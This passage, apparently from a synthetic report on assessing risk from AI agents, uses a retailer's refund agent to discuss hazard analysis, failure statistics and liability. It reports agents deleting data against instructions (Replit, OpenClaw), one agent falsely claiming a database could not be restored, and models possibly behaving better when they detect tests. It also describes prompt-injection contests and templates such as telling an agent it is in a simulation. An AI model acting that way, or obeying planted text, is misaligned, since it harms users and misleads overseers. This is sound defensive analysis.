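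| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent pays again after it has settled the claim |

The last example shows what the fourth step adds. The payment service sends the refund, but its confirmation arrives late. The agent sees no confirmation and tries again, so the customer gets two refunds. The service carried out both requests correctly, and the agent's retry was reasonable given the information it had. Someone reviewing each component separately might have recorded "the payment service is slow" and rated it an inconvenience.

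STPA is also the most likely of these methods to reveal wrongful refusals, because analysts using it look for missing actions as well as harmful ones. A security checklist would probably leave out such refusals.

The method is laborious, and it covers only what the analyst includes in the drawing. If the drawing doesn't show that customers may use their own agents, the analysis will miss that possibility. The method suits the refund agent because only three of the agent's actions change anything: replying to a customer, updating a record and paying. It would suit a general-purpose assistant poorly, as would a tool inventory.

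The fourth step is also difficult because a language model, unlike a thermostat, contains no rule that an analyst can read to see why it acts. The analyst can list plausible reasons for an unsafe payment without knowing whether the list is complete.

The retailer could sensibly start with a quick pass through OWASP's list and GovTech's register, which cover known attacks. It could then use STPA, which is slower, on those three actions, where mistakes cost money.

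### Looking for hazards by experiment

All these methods require somebody to think of the hazard. Testers can also attack a system and see what happens. Ghosh and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm Lakera, did this with NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant. When a user uploads documents and asks for a report, the assistant searches the documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with more searches and formats the result.

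The testers used software probes to insert attacks directly into the retrieved text, as if the search had found them. If they had instead hidden a malicious document among the uploads and read the final report, they wouldn't have known whether a failed attack had been resisted by the model or never retrieved by the search. They put other attacks into the user's own request. Further probes scored the first summary, the refined summary and the final report.

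The team wrote 22 scenarios. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as information on producing methamphetamine. In others, an innocent user asked about cystic fibrosis or Amazon's finances, while planted text tried to add a phishing link or falsify the figures. Each scenario had 21 versions of the attack, and the team ran each version five times:

22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310 runs.

A score of 0 meant that the attack had failed and 1 that it had fully succeeded. The average scores were:

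| Where the attack entered | First summary | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Retrieved text | 0.38 | 0.17 |

Attacks in the user's request did not become less effective. The small rise in their effect is probably not worth interpreting, especially as a language model did much of the scoring and agreed exactly with human graders on only 76.8% of a sample of 99 outputs. Attacks in retrieved text lost more than half their effect. The paper reports reductions of 68% and 65% at the two later stages, but its scores fit only if those were the shares that remained after each stage, since 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 is about 0.17.

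The difference probably arises because each later stage rewrites the report around the user's request. Planted text about something else tends to drop out, but a harmful request stays because every stage works on it.

Despite this fading, at least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. The team then instructed the final stage to leave out unrelated links and text, and retested a few of the weakest scenarios. The average score fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded fully in each retested scenario.

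The experiment is more useful for showing where attacks spread than how agents behave in general. The research assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps and has read-only tools, so it is close to an ordinary workflow. The experiment also tested only deliberate attacks, so it would not reveal accidental failures such as inherited mistakes and misread policies.

The fading of these attacks should not reassure the retailer much, because the refund agent can't undo a payment the way a research assistant can drop a bad link from its next draft. A customer's email is also both the request and the untrusted text, and in that respect it resembles the route on which attacks did not fade.

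### Agents that are safe alone and fail together

Testing a single agent can show whether it does its own job, but reveals little about what it will do with another agent's output. If each agent checks only its own part, the task as a whole may go unchecked. Reid and colleagues cite a study that attributed roughly a third of the failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents.

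They illustrate this with a hypothetical travel booking. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes on the request accurately, in plain sentences, to a booking agent. The message doesn't mention a departure airport or a class of travel, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. Neither agent does anything absurd by itself. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, the empty field for the departure airport would stop the booking until someone filled it in.

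A false statement can also gain credibility as agents pass it to one another. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. One of them, using OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. The agents then treated the file as evidence that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

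Using models from different companies is a common way to keep agents from making the same mistakes, but it helps less than one might hope. The Village agents already came from more than one company. Reid and colleagues also cite Kim and others, who compared over 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

One agent can also end up using another's permissions. Suppose an agent that isn't allowed to issue refunds asks one that is. If the second agent assumes the request is authorised, it issues the refund, and the restriction on the first agent has no effect. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. It is an old problem in computing, but language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question a user's authority.

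Deliberate attacks can spread along the same connections. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one bot's output becomes another's input. An attacker can inject an instruction for each agent that reads it to repeat it, so that it spreads like a computer virus.

Moltbook shows how quickly people will try prompt injection. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) examined 19,802 posts from 72 hours in January 2026 and found 506 attempts, or 2.6% of the posts. Some asked any agent reading them to vote for the post and follow a particular account. One account posted 60 of them, nearly all identical.

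These figures count attempts. Riegler and Gautam call the techniques effective, but they did not measure how many agents obeyed, so the figures don't support that claim. SecurityWeek reports that about 17,000 people had set up the site's 1.5 million registered agents, so the number of agents is also a poor guide to how many people were involved. Ghosh and colleagues tested one attack that tried to copy itself from stage to stage of the research assistant, and it never succeeded. That is one scenario in one system, but it is a reason not to assume that every injection will spread. Moltbook does show that an agent reading public text can be expected to encounter planted instructions routinely.

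These risks apply to the refund agent in two ways, even though it works alone. First, a customer may use an agent to write the complaint and answer questions about it, which the scope statement allows for. Second, although the refund agent keeps no memory between cases, it updates order records that later runs will read. If one run writes that a customer "returned both kettles" when only one came back, the next run will have no evidence that the record is wrong. The order database can then have the same effect as the empty file in the AI Village. It can also store a planted instruction for a later run to read.

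### Hazards for the refund agent

The retailer's first hazard list has eight entries:

1. Planted text in an email leads the agent to pay a refund that isn't due, or to send one customer's details to another.
2. The agent opens the wrong order, and every later step relies on it.
3. The agent misreads an ambiguous line in the refund policy and repeats the error in every similar case.
4. The agent refuses a valid claim, or closes the case before the customer has replied.
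5. A payment confirmation arrives late, and the agent pays the same refund twice.
6. Someone sends many false claims for less than £200, and the agent pays them one by one without exceeding its permissions.
7. The agent writes a false statement or a planted instruction into an order record, and a later run relies on it.
8. A customer's own agent leaves out an important detail, or claims an approval that no member of staff gave.

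## Estimating how likely a failure is

The retailer has identified eight hazards, but it doesn't know which to expect every day and which may never happen. It can estimate probabilities from past records or from tests. Records were enough for the forklift truck, but public records of AI failures are of very little use for estimating frequency. Tests measure common mistakes well, but rare or deliberate failures poorly. Some hazards will also need expert judgement.

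### Public incident databases

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor as two of the best-known public collections of AI incidents. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system. The OECD's monitor uses clusters of news articles about the same event, and also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

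If the refund agent paid the wrong customer, the event would fit the AI Incident Database's definition, but it would probably never appear there. The retailer might not notice the mistake, and if it did, it would correct the payment and tell nobody. Few customers would contact a journalist about a refund for a kettle.

The events that do appear are not a fair sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to the US securities regulator, warns that relying on media reports gives too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, which may reflect how many people use and write about ChatGPT as much as how often it fails. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that reporting favours sudden,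 alarming events over harm that builds up slowly. Wrongful refusals of small refunds would be missing for the same reason.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) covers agents specifically, but it warns readers not to use its counts to estimate how common incidents are. It samples public disclosures, so a supplier that publishes its faults looks worse than one that hides them. It also gives each malware campaign a single record, however many victims there were.

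The more basic problem is that nobody knows how many runs there have been. Fifty incidents would be alarming in ten thousand runs and trivial in ten billion. *A pragmatic classification framework* argues that a database count is a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many events go unreported. That may be right, but the retailer can't calculate a failure rate from a lower bound on the number of harms alone.

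The retailer also cannot easily tell whether an incident involved an agent like its own, because public databases generally lack activity logs, system details and information about tools (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). The EU's AI Act now requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which may eventually produce fuller records.

The databases are more useful for finding hazards than for rating them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. One such case shows that an agent can ignore an instruction, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents do so.

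A company's own records are better because the company knows how many cases it handled. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses, the failures that somebody catches before they take effect, as aviation has done for years. If a clerk had to approve the refund agent's drafts at first, each rejected draft would be a near miss, and the company could divide the number of rejections by the number of drafts to get a failure rate. Insurers' claims data, which might normally fill such gaps, also leave out most small failures.

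### Ten steps at 99%

Suppose the refund agent gets each of its ten steps right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

If an agent handles 1,000 cases a day, each case takes ten steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct, about 96 cases a day will go wrong. At 99.9% per step, about 10 will go wrong. Reducing that to one a day would require 99.99%.

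An agent can perform well on individual steps and still do poorly on the whole task because its errors compound. *LEAD* (2026) reports that language models' accuracy falls rapidly over long sequences even when each step is simple. Larger models get more individual steps right, but their errors still compound.

Real steps are not independent, though. An agent that opens the wrong order may see that it contains no kettle and search again. If it caught half its mistakes before they mattered, the effective error rate would be 0.5% per step, and about 49 cases a day would go wrong.

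In other runs, one mistake leads to more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that earlier errors contributed to later ones in 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These figures are rough because people often disagree about which step of a run was wrong.

Such repetition does not necessarily change the number of failed cases. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct when every earlier step was correct, 96 cases a day still contain a mistake, whatever the agent does afterwards. But those cases may go much more badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, concludes that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but has not been confirmed. It suggests that runs tend to end either fine or badly off course, and that researchers cannot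 yet reliably predict what causes the bad ones.

Mistakes such as the misread refund policy also repeat, which probably matters more to the retailer. If 50 of each day's cases concern orders with two identical items, a single cause produces 50 failures a day. Correcting one sentence would prevent all of them, but a test would miss the problem if it included no such orders.

### What a clean test proves

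The 99% was an assumption. To replace it with a measurement, the retailer has to run the agent on test cases and count the failures.

Imagine that it completes 300 runs and finds none. The true failure rate, *p*, may still be above zero, because an agent that fails occasionally can get through 300 runs by luck. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

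(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the refund agent it gives:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | What the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 faulty cases a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
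| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 100 days |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, but a manager who hears "300 tests, no failures" is unlikely to realize that there could still be ten faulty refunds a day.

The bottom row matters for hazards that the retailer would find hard to accept even a few times a year, such as emailing one customer's details to another. Running the agent 300,000 times is possible because many copies can work at once. Checking the results is harder, since a person spending one minute on each run would need 5,000 hours.

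If the test finds one failure in *n* runs, the bound rises to roughly 4.7/*n*, or about 1.6% for 300 runs. Fixing the fault produces a different agent, so the count should start again from zero with fresh cases. Repeating the failed case successfully is not enough to report a clean test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that a disappointing score was good enough.

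The formula is also valid only if the runs are independent and the cases resemble the agent's real work. Running 60 cases five times each gives 300 runs, but they don't test any kind of case missing from the 60.

### Average success and consistency

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs sounds fairly dependable. If eight customers send the same complaint and each run has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight get the right answer is

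0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it fails unpredictably or always on the same cases. Two agents could both succeed in 90% of runs, one because it has a 90% chance of success on every case, and the other because it always succeeds on nine cases out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If each case is run eight times, the first agent has a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times on any given case, while the second does so on 90% of cases.

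Rabanser and colleagues use a score that separates the two. They run each task several times, calculate (2*p* − 1)² from its success rate *p*, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The erratic agent would score 0.64 and the predictable one 1.

Both agents would get 100 cases a day wrong at the retailer. The predictable agent is easier to manage, because testers can find the cases it fails on and send them to staff. But its failures may fall on the same customers every time, such as those who write in poor English. High consistency is therefore desirable only if somebody has found out what the agent consistently gets wrong.

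### How reliable agents were in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks five times. In the τ-bench tasks, an agent handles customer service for an airline, which involves talking to a simulated customer, looking things up in a database, and changing bookings or issuing refunds. The team also reworded the instructions, rearranged the data that tools returned and deliberately made some tool calls fail.

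Consistency was low for every model, including the newest, so agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every attempt. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching the same task. Agents handled failed tool calls well, but many had trouble when the testers rephrased a request, which is a problem for a retailer whose customers may describe the same fault in different words.

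In recent models, the stated chance of success matched the actual success rate more closely, but the models' ability to identify which particular runs had failed generally improved only on τ-bench, not on GAIA. The retailer should be cautious about letting the agent decide which cases to pass to staff, since that works only if the agent can recognise its own likely failures.

The τ-bench results are the closest published equivalent to a trial of the refund agent. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. Across all the models, the most common violation was getting a charge or refund wrong.

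Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Their measurements support this for the two sets of tasks, though they tested only one software set-up on each. The figures are less suitable for approving an agent. Each model attempted 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if every run succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 2.3%, or 23 cases a day for the retailer, and the runs would cover only 26 situations.

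They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that it is common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic. The retailer should therefore estimate a separate likelihood for each hazard instead of one failure rate for the agent.

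### How often attacks succeed

Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, which need different experiments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. Contestants planted instructions in emails, web pages and files that an agent would read during an ordinary task. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

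The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because the contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The rates don't forecast how often a company will suffer an attack. Even at 0.5%, repeated attempts can succeed. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the number of successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

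Newer models do better against known attacks. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test by Gray Swan that used 1,804 attacks selected from such contests. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another company. In the scenarios that used ordinary tools, the category closest to the refund agent, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.0%.

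The same document shows how much depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which are detectors that check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

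| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

If every attempt against Fable 5.1 had the same 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would almost certainly break all 40. But without probes, nine were never broken, so some set-ups evidently fail repeatedly while others hold. The retailer cannot learn which kind it has built from an average over coding tasks, so it needs to attack its own agent, using its own email format and payment tool.

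Anthropic calls this test deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker would not usually know the target's set-up or get 200 attempts unnoticed. Even comparisons between models need care. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test, in which Gray Swan's attacker planted text in 85 recorded agent sessions. It warns that replaying a session on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour, and that an attacker trained against Claude may not suit other models as well.

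### Why a capability score is not a safety score

Suppliers often publish scores that look like evidence of reliability. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives the model's score as 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. When the index first appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

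This is strong evidence that agents can do far more paid work than they could a year earlier, but it doesn't show how safe they are. A project counts as a failure whether the agent delivered a dull logo or deleted the client's files, and the briefs contain no hostile instructions.

A more capable model may not be harder to attack. At launch, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most capable model for coding and knowledge work, yet in the coding test the attacker succeeded about 30 times as often against it as against Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between models' scores on a science exam and their resistance to attack, and with just 13 models, that link could easily have been due to chance.

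### What more runs cannot fix

The rule of three deals with bad luck in sampling. Some errors are just as large after a million runs as after a hundred.

The test cases may differ from real ones. Developers tend to write tidy complaints with one item and one problem, while customers attach blurred photographs, mention three orders at once and change their minds. The retailer can make its tests more realistic by replaying old emails with the personal details removed. But a replay stops being realistic when the agent asks a new question, because a recorded customer cannot answer it. A simulated customer can reply, though it may be more patient and coherent than real people are. Old emails were also written to human clerks, so they won't include instructions hidden in white text to manipulate an AI agent.

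Attackers also change their methods. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist every familiar pattern and fall for a new one. A fraudster targeting the retailer will see which emails produced money and send more like them. Many tests also give the attacker only one message, while a customer can keep replying. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo tried to get GPT-5.2 to break its safety rules, Promptfoo's success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% over several turns. This kind of attack differs from prompt injection, but the result is a good reason to test whole conversations.

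A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An inbox with one email in it, or a customer called Test User, could be enough of a clue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a model follows the rules more carefully when it detects a test, extra runs only measure its test behaviour more precisely. Realistic cases make detection harder, and a supervised trial on live work makes it harder still, but neither proves that the model will behave the same way after deployment.

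Finally, the grader may be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including wrong answer keys. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' measured accuracy and made them look much less overconfident, because a correct answer given with high confidence counts as overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

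People can't read 300,000 runs, so large tests need automated graders, which are often language models themselves. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good runs. In 10,000 runs, there would be about 10 real failures and 100 false alarms, few enough for staff to check. Missed failures are a bigger problem because staff don't check the runs that the grader passes, and more runs won't reveal a kind of failure that it always misses. If the grader misses half of all failures, 300 runs with none flagged give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2% instead of 1%.

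The best protection is to grade what happened rather than what the agent reported. Dziemian and colleagues used ordinary software to check whether an agent had made the harmful tool call, and in most scenarios used a language model only to judge the agent's visible answer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts a trial as successful only if it leaves the stored data correct and causes no side effects. For a refund, the grader should check the payment service, the order record and every email the agent sent, because a message saying "your refund is on its way" is weak evidence that the refund was issued.

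### Expert estimates and scenario models

Some hazards have no useful past records and can't be tested realistically. For example, the retailer can't count how many fraudsters will attack its refund agent until the agent has launched. It still has to decide whether to launch, and if it doesn't estimate the number, its decision will rest on an unstated guess.

A structured procedure improves the guess. The assessor asks several people with different experience, perhaps a fraud investigator, a security engineer and a senior refund clerk. Each privately gives a low, a high and a best estimate, with reasons. They compare their reasons, then revise their estimates privately so that they don't defer to the most senior person. The assessor can also ask them questions with known answers and give more weight to people whose ranges usually contain the right answer. Engineers have used such methods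 to estimate the likelihood of rare accidents in nuclear plants, because they could not wait for data.

It also helps to divide a hard question into easier ones. *Quantifying Automation Risk* separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that the failure turns into harm, which depends on how much the system does without human review. For planted text in an email, the retailer could build a small scenario model:

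successful attacks per day = planted emails per day × share that the agent obeys.

Because nobody reviews refunds of up to £200 beforehand, the model assumes that every successful attack causes harm. Suppose the experts put planted text at somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 emails, and there is one email per case. That means between 0.1 and 10 planted emails a day. As a stand-in for the retailer's own attack test, take the contest's range of 0.5% to 8.5%. The two extremes are

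0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a day and 10 × 0.085 = 0.85 a day,

or one successful attack every five and a half years at one end and about six a week at the other.

Even a range this wide helps the retailer decide what to measure next. The experts' estimates of how many planted emails will arrive span a factor of 100, while the range for the success rate spans a factor of only 17. The retailer would therefore learn more from scanning incoming mail for hidden text during a trial than from testing another thousand attacks. The result is also too uncertain for the retailer to launch the agent and hope that attacks are rare.

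Even with better inputs, the calculation would wrongly treat the number of attacks and their success rate as independent. One successful attack would encourage many more, so the retailer might lose nothing for a year and then lose money every day for a week.

Expert estimates also have limits. Few questions about agents have known answers, and those answers soon go out of date. Experts who have read the same few studies may agree and still be wrong. Readers can also mistake a guess for a measurement once it appears in a spreadsheet.

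Even the companies that build the models rely heavily on judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety tests, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that ratings for new models are still "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He wants Anthropic to state what result would have triggered a higher risk rating for biology. The retailer can take that advice by writing down, before it sees any results, what rate of wrong refunds would stop the launch.

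For its eight hazards, the retailer could combine the sources like this:

| Hazard | Main source for the likelihood | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in an email | Attacks on its own agent, with an expert estimate of how many will arrive | Attackers adapt |
| Wrong order opened | Tests on past cases, with extra cases of shared surnames | Extra cases distort the average unless the tester adjusts for them |
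| Misread refund policy | Test cases for each clause of the policy | Nobody may think of the ambiguous case |
| Valid claim refused | Staff decide a sample of refused claims again | Staff may disagree about the right answer |
| Refund paid twice | Tests with delayed payment confirmations | The retailer also needs to know how often real delays occur |
| Many small false claims | Fraud records from the years with human clerks | Fraudsters may treat an agent differently |
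| False statement in an order record | Tests that run two cases on one order | The second case may come months later |
| A customer's own agent misleads it | Expert estimate | There is hardly any experience to draw on |

The retailer should record these estimates as ranges and note which version of the model they apply to, because an update could change any of them.

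## Estimating how bad a failure would be, and for whom

The retailer now has a rough likelihood for most of its hazards, but likelihood alone is a poor way to rank them. The agent might refund the wrong item every day, costing £30 each time. It might email one customer's home address to another only once a year, but that could be disastrous for someone hiding from a violent former partner.

### What makes an agent's failure severe

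How badly a forklift truck hurts someone depends mostly on its weight and speed. With an agent, severity depends on whether anyone can undo the action, how fast the agent repeats it, how far its permissions reach and how long it runs before somebody notices. For failures that cost money, these factors combine in simple arithmetic:

loss = cost per action × actions per hour × hours until the agent stops − money recovered.

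Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay £200 on every request, when the average should be £30. Each case costs an extra £170 on average. About 42 cases arrive an hour, so the retailer loses roughly £7,000 an hour until someone stops the agent.

When agents act quickly, people also have less time to stop a fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Reid and colleagues summarise it, treats agent failures as a distinctive danger because humans have fewer chances to intervene.

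The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, built an agent to handle internal IT requests and scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It doesn't work on the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

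Scoring each type of action is sensible because one agent can do both trivial and dangerous things. But Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, which seems too generous. An engineer can reset a password again in a minute, but if the agent gave the first new password to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor read before the second reset. A biweekly audit might not find the mistake for days. The assessor should ask whether anyone can reverse the consequences as well as the action.

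Overpaid refunds can also be hard to recover. The retailer may have a legal right to the money, but writing to 3,000 customers to ask for £170 each would take time and damage goodwill, and the fraudsters among them wouldn't reply.

### Two deletions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database during a declared freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

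The agent then said that nobody could restore the database. But Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked, according to the Register article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). If he had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent. An assessor should therefore have someone test the backups before deployment, because the agent's account of the damage may be wrong.

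SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, as well as better restore functions. These changes reduce what the agent can reach and make damage easier to repair, so the same mistake would do less harm, but they don't make the agent follow instructions more reliably.

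The second case is from February 2026 and involves OpenClaw, the personal assistant described earlier. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used it on a test inbox for weeks with good results, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. The real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost.

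Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduces the messages that followed. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on.

The Daily Star reports that the agent deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them. Many email services keep deleted messages in a bin for a few weeks, so the permanent damage may have been small, but payment services have no equivalent.

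Yue noticed the problem within minutes, but that didn't help much. The hours in the loss formula must therefore run until the agent stops. For the refund agent, the retailer should find out who can switch off payments at 3 am on a Sunday and how long it would take.

### The deployer answers for its agent

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother. The airline's chatbot suggested Moffatt could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later said the airline did not allow this. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, whose decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out the dispute.

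Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission" (Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

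The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But a company that has to answer for a chatbot's advice will find it hard to deny responsibility for an agent that refuses a refund. Such an error could also cost more than this small award, because a chatbot that misstates a policy may misstate it to everyone who asks. A thousand similar awards would come to about $650,000.

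The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes the same position on agents, and mentions refunds as one of their uses. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the business is responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, so wrongful refusals could eventually cost the retailer far more than the refunds it withheld.

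The retailer should therefore count the whole loss as its own. Its contract with the model's supplier may let it recover some of the money, but such contracts usually cap what the supplier has to pay.

### How much of a loss belongs to the AI

In autumn 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The operation took five months, and one of the exchange's own AI tools played a part. The news stories *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) summarise Binance's incident report.

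- June: an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who did what on the team.
- September: a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, went through several interviews with a company that did not exist and downloaded a coding test containing malware.
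- 20 October: the hackers used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- 29 October: they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. In four minutes they took 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they kept moving other assets for nearly four hours.

By 3 November Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which leaves about $3.45 billion.

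Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI makes hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). But Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI. Segal says the other steps were classic techniques and that "none of it required a model." Cybore sells a product that detects suspicious behaviour on video calls, so Segal stands to gain from attention to fake interviews. Still, the published timeline fits Segal's account better, because it includes Binance's AI tool but no AI of the hackers' own.

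Deciding how much of the $6.3 billion to blame on the tool is much harder. The theft might also have failed if the second engineer had refused the coding test, or if the stolen credentials had not worked. An assessor could blame the entire loss on each of these steps, but the total would then be several times the amount stolen.

A better method is to ask how likely the hackers were to succeed without the tool:

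loss due to the tool = total loss × (1 − chance of success without it).

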